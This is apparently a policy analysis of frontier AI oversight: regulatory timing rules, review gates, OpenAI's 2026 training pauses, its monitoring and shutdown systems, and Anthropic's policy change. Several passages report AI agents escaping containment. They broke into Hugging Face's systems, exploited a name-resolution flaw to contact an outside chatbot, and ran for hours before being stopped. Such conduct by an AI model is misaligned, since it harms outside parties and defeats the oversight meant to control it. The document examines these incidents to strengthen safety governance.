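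California's SB 53 doesn't set a testing schedule. A large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries can cover models that are never released. But the rule requires reports rather than new tests, so two consecutive summaries could rely on the same tests.

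*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state power to check their claims. The paper adds that California still has to address the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. Developers must publish a safety framework and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act sets no interval between tests.

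| Rule | Duty | Timing | Does faster progress bring it forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Lighter tests | Trigger points the developer defines | Only if they depend on computation or development stage |
| EU Code | Full risk assessment | Before release in the EU | Only if releases become more frequent |
| EU Code | Reconsider reports on the most capable models | At least every six months | Only if staff notice a material change |
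| SB 53 | Report on a new model | By its release | Only if releases become more frequent |
| SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | No |
| RAISE Act | Report on a serious incident | Within 72 hours | No |

At double the baseline pace, effective compute grows threefold in three months and ninefold in six. A developer could therefore meet every deadline while the authorities are still reading about models far weaker than its newest one.

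### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both the European and the Californian requirements. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said its voluntary Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it judges the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules. OpenAI can therefore meet the six-month deadline without writing a new report or running a new test.

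The exception for unchanged abilities is circular, like OpenAI's voluntary rule on unexpected increases, because staff may need a test to notice a change. The exception for an upcoming release makes sense because the new model will need its own assessment, but the release may be delayed. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). If a developer skips an update because of a planned release and then delays that release, the old report stays in place for longer than intended.

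OpenAI is less definite about the lighter tests. It says it "may from time to time" run them at appropriate trigger points, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Neither trigger would force a test partway through training. The document also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade human oversight. A model that OpenAI keeps for its own research could become much better at that research without triggering any of these duties, although the Preparedness Framework separately covers some internal agents.

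In other respects the framework is more cautious. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. When it accepts a model's remaining risks, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so would no longer hold. A doubling in the pace of progress could be one such condition, so that an assessment would lapse sooner if progress sped up. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update a report do not include the pace of progress.

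### How a gate limits growth

A review gate is a point that a model cannot pass until its developer has completed an assessment. Suppose a developer stops improving its model after every fourfold rise in effective compute and starts again only when it has the test results. The growth during the test, G^D in the earlier formula, becomes 1. The buffer then has to exceed only

k × e,

where k is the size of the step and e the elicitation gap. With a fourfold step and a sixfold buffer, testers can underestimate the model by a factor of up to 1.5, whether effective compute is growing ninefold a year or ten-billionfold. Nobody needs to predict how fast progress will be.

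The disadvantage is the time spent waiting. The next table shows what happens if each test takes a month and the developer makes no progress during that month.

| | Baseline | Doubled pace | Compounding, low end | Compounding, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent waiting | 12% | 21% | 29% | 58% |
| Growth in a year without a gate | 9× | 81× | 1,000× | 10 billion× |
| Growth in a year with a gate | 7× | 32× | 130× | 16,000× |

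The gate slows development most when progress is fastest. Even if AI could deliver each fourfold improvement instantly, requiring a month-long test before each one would limit growth to twelve improvements a year, which is still an enormous increase of about 17-millionfold (4^12).

In practice, researchers would keep looking for better methods while the model was on hold. If they then applied several months of ideas at once, the next version could be more than four times better before anyone had tested it. The developer therefore has to estimate the size of each step before taking it. This is easier than predicting the pace of progress for a whole year, but it still requires a measure that includes post-training. A gate also doesn't improve elicitation, so testers who miss a powerful technique can still let a dangerous model through.

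OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorized behavior. A review gate at release does not limit what a developer trains or uses internally. To cap the capability growth that uses up a safety buffer, the gate has to come before further training.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

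### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI came close to this second kind of gate in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

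OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It said the cost and the delays to its research were great. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much compute as the monitored models used to produce their output. Anthropic did not pause, and Constantin (2026) reported at the time, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that it saw no need to.

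OpenAI began its next pause on September 20, after an agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as other problems emerged, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

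These pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt its most important work and restart it within weeks. They are weaker evidence that gates based on capability tests work. OpenAI paused in September because of an incident, and in August partly because of an incident and partly because of the preliminary finding about Astra. It used the pauses to repair containment and monitoring, and in September it stopped evaluations as well as training, whereas a gate would have held back training so that testers could finish.

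Stopping the tests was reasonable because the attack on Hugging Face had started during an evaluation. But a developer can't rely on a review gate unless it has somewhere safe to run the tests. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which would shorten the wait.

Neither pause preserved much of a safety buffer by itself. An eleven-day halt in progress avoids about 7% growth in effective compute at the baseline pace, or 14% at double that pace. Both pauses were also shorter than a careful month-long round of capability tests. Their main benefit was the protection OpenAI added before it resumed.

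### Safety cases and stage reviews

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

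Under principles proposed by OpenAI, several senior managers would review the documentation for a training run, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected training would pause automatically. Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority under commercial pressure to approve a run too readily. But all the reviewers work for the company, and a manager whose performance review also depends on shipping models may hesitate to use the veto.

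OpenAI set out its wider rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a review.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, staff test whether the model evades restrictions and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying past coding sessions. Before public release, they run more safety tests, and outside evaluators examine the most capable models.

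The review before internal deployment fills an important gap in release-based rules. However, OpenAI's research models do substantial work before they leave the first stage. The November document mentions a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Agents that can do this could also help design the next model. To limit this help, OpenAI would have to enforce its proposed gate on training as well as reviews between stages, and include tests of research ability in the safety case.

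The November rules also cover emergencies. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects all research jobs that run models and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops if the system fails. In the September incident, the monitoring software detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent still ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

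The 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to act, which could be an hour after detection. Under its August procedure, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

An hour's delay hardly matters for a safety buffer, though it can matter a great deal when an agent is attacking another company's systems. Even at the high end of the compounding range, effective compute grows by less than 1% in two and a half hours. A fast shutdown helps enforce a gate because a decision to stop training takes effect everywhere at once, including in jobs that individual researchers have set up.

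### Anthropic's retreat from unilateral pauses

Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training was a gate of the strictest kind. Its 2026 policy makes most delays depend on what competitors do.

When Anthropic announced the change in February 2026, it said that making safeguards a requirement for training and launching models under the old policy had pushed staff to develop better ways of blocking dangerous requests. The company put its next level of protection into force in May 2025. This is some evidence that a gate can speed up safety work as well as slow development, but it comes from the company's assessment of itself, and Anthropic met that level at reasonable cost without a long pause.

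Anthropic expected higher levels to be much harder. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic could have had to pause training indefinitely if a model needed such protection, with no way to end the pause.

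Ambiguous test results were another reason. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

That delay is as much an argument for gates as against them. If a developer had waited for the trial, its next model would not have made the results out of date. But waiting would not have made the results clearer, and rivals would have continued. A gate needs a rule for unclear results as well as for failures. When Anthropic has been unsure, it has added the relevant safeguards, which lets development continue if those safeguards are ready.

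The new policy relies more on public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress on these but does not treat them as firm commitments, and it can revise them more easily than a gate. In May 2026, for instance, it moved one security deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on other protections first. That may have been the right choice, but training did not have to wait for the delayed security work, as it might have under the old rule.

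A delay that depends on competitors is least likely when several companies are closely matched, which is also when each has the strongest reason to use AI to speed up its research. The gate could therefore disappear when fixed testing schedules are most likely to fail.

### Waiting alone or together

The case against acting alone gets stronger as progress speeds up. At the baseline pace, a developer with the fourfold gate and month-long tests spends about 1.4 months of each year waiting, and an otherwise identical rival without a gate gains that much on it each year. The rival gains 2.5 months at double the pace and seven months at the high end of the compounding range. By then, a seven-month lead could put the rival's model hundreds of thousands of times ahead in effective compute. If the careful developer falls that far behind, its gate no longer has much effect on the world's most dangerous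 models.

These figures exaggerate the loss if researchers can do useful work during the wait. Faster tests also reduce the loss. At the high end, cutting a test from a month to a week lowers the share of time spent waiting from 58% to 24%. But because every extra day of testing holds up the whole company, a gate gives the developer a reason to shorten tests that ought to be thorough. The staff who run the tests therefore need protection from pressure by colleagues waiting for the results.

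If all leading developers stop at the same threshold, none gains a lead by skipping the test. OpenAI has proposed a similar arrangement, in which developers would show at each of a series of thresholds that their safeguards are adequate before they continue, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and says its own pause hurt it competitively.

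The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a model would pass. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, so it would not replace tests for dangerous capabilities. To help compare progress between companies, OpenAI has published changes over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Perplexity is hard to link to any particular danger and, like Anthropic's old compute trigger, can miss much of what post-training adds. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

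A shared gate also requires each company to believe that the others are waiting, but outsiders can't easily observe training inside a private data center. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore calls for government measures that change developers' incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier, though the company had not yet published the details. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, and says it is already building a voluntary effort with other developers, with or without government support.

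Governments have shown limited interest in compulsory review gates. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China, though he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. It wants to help establish best practice that could later become formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

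In October 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 15, 2027 to publish policy options for directly targeting the pace of AI development, or to explain why it had decided not to. Its existing proposals focus on stopping the deployment of dangerous systems. Anthropic now thinks that may not be enough, because automated research could advance faster than governance or safety measures, and "speed itself could become an important risk factor".

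Governments have little time to legislate. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Even if Anthropic publishes a detailed proposal on time, governments would still have to agree on a threshold, find a way to check compliance and pass the rules. Until they do, developers will decide whether to halt training.
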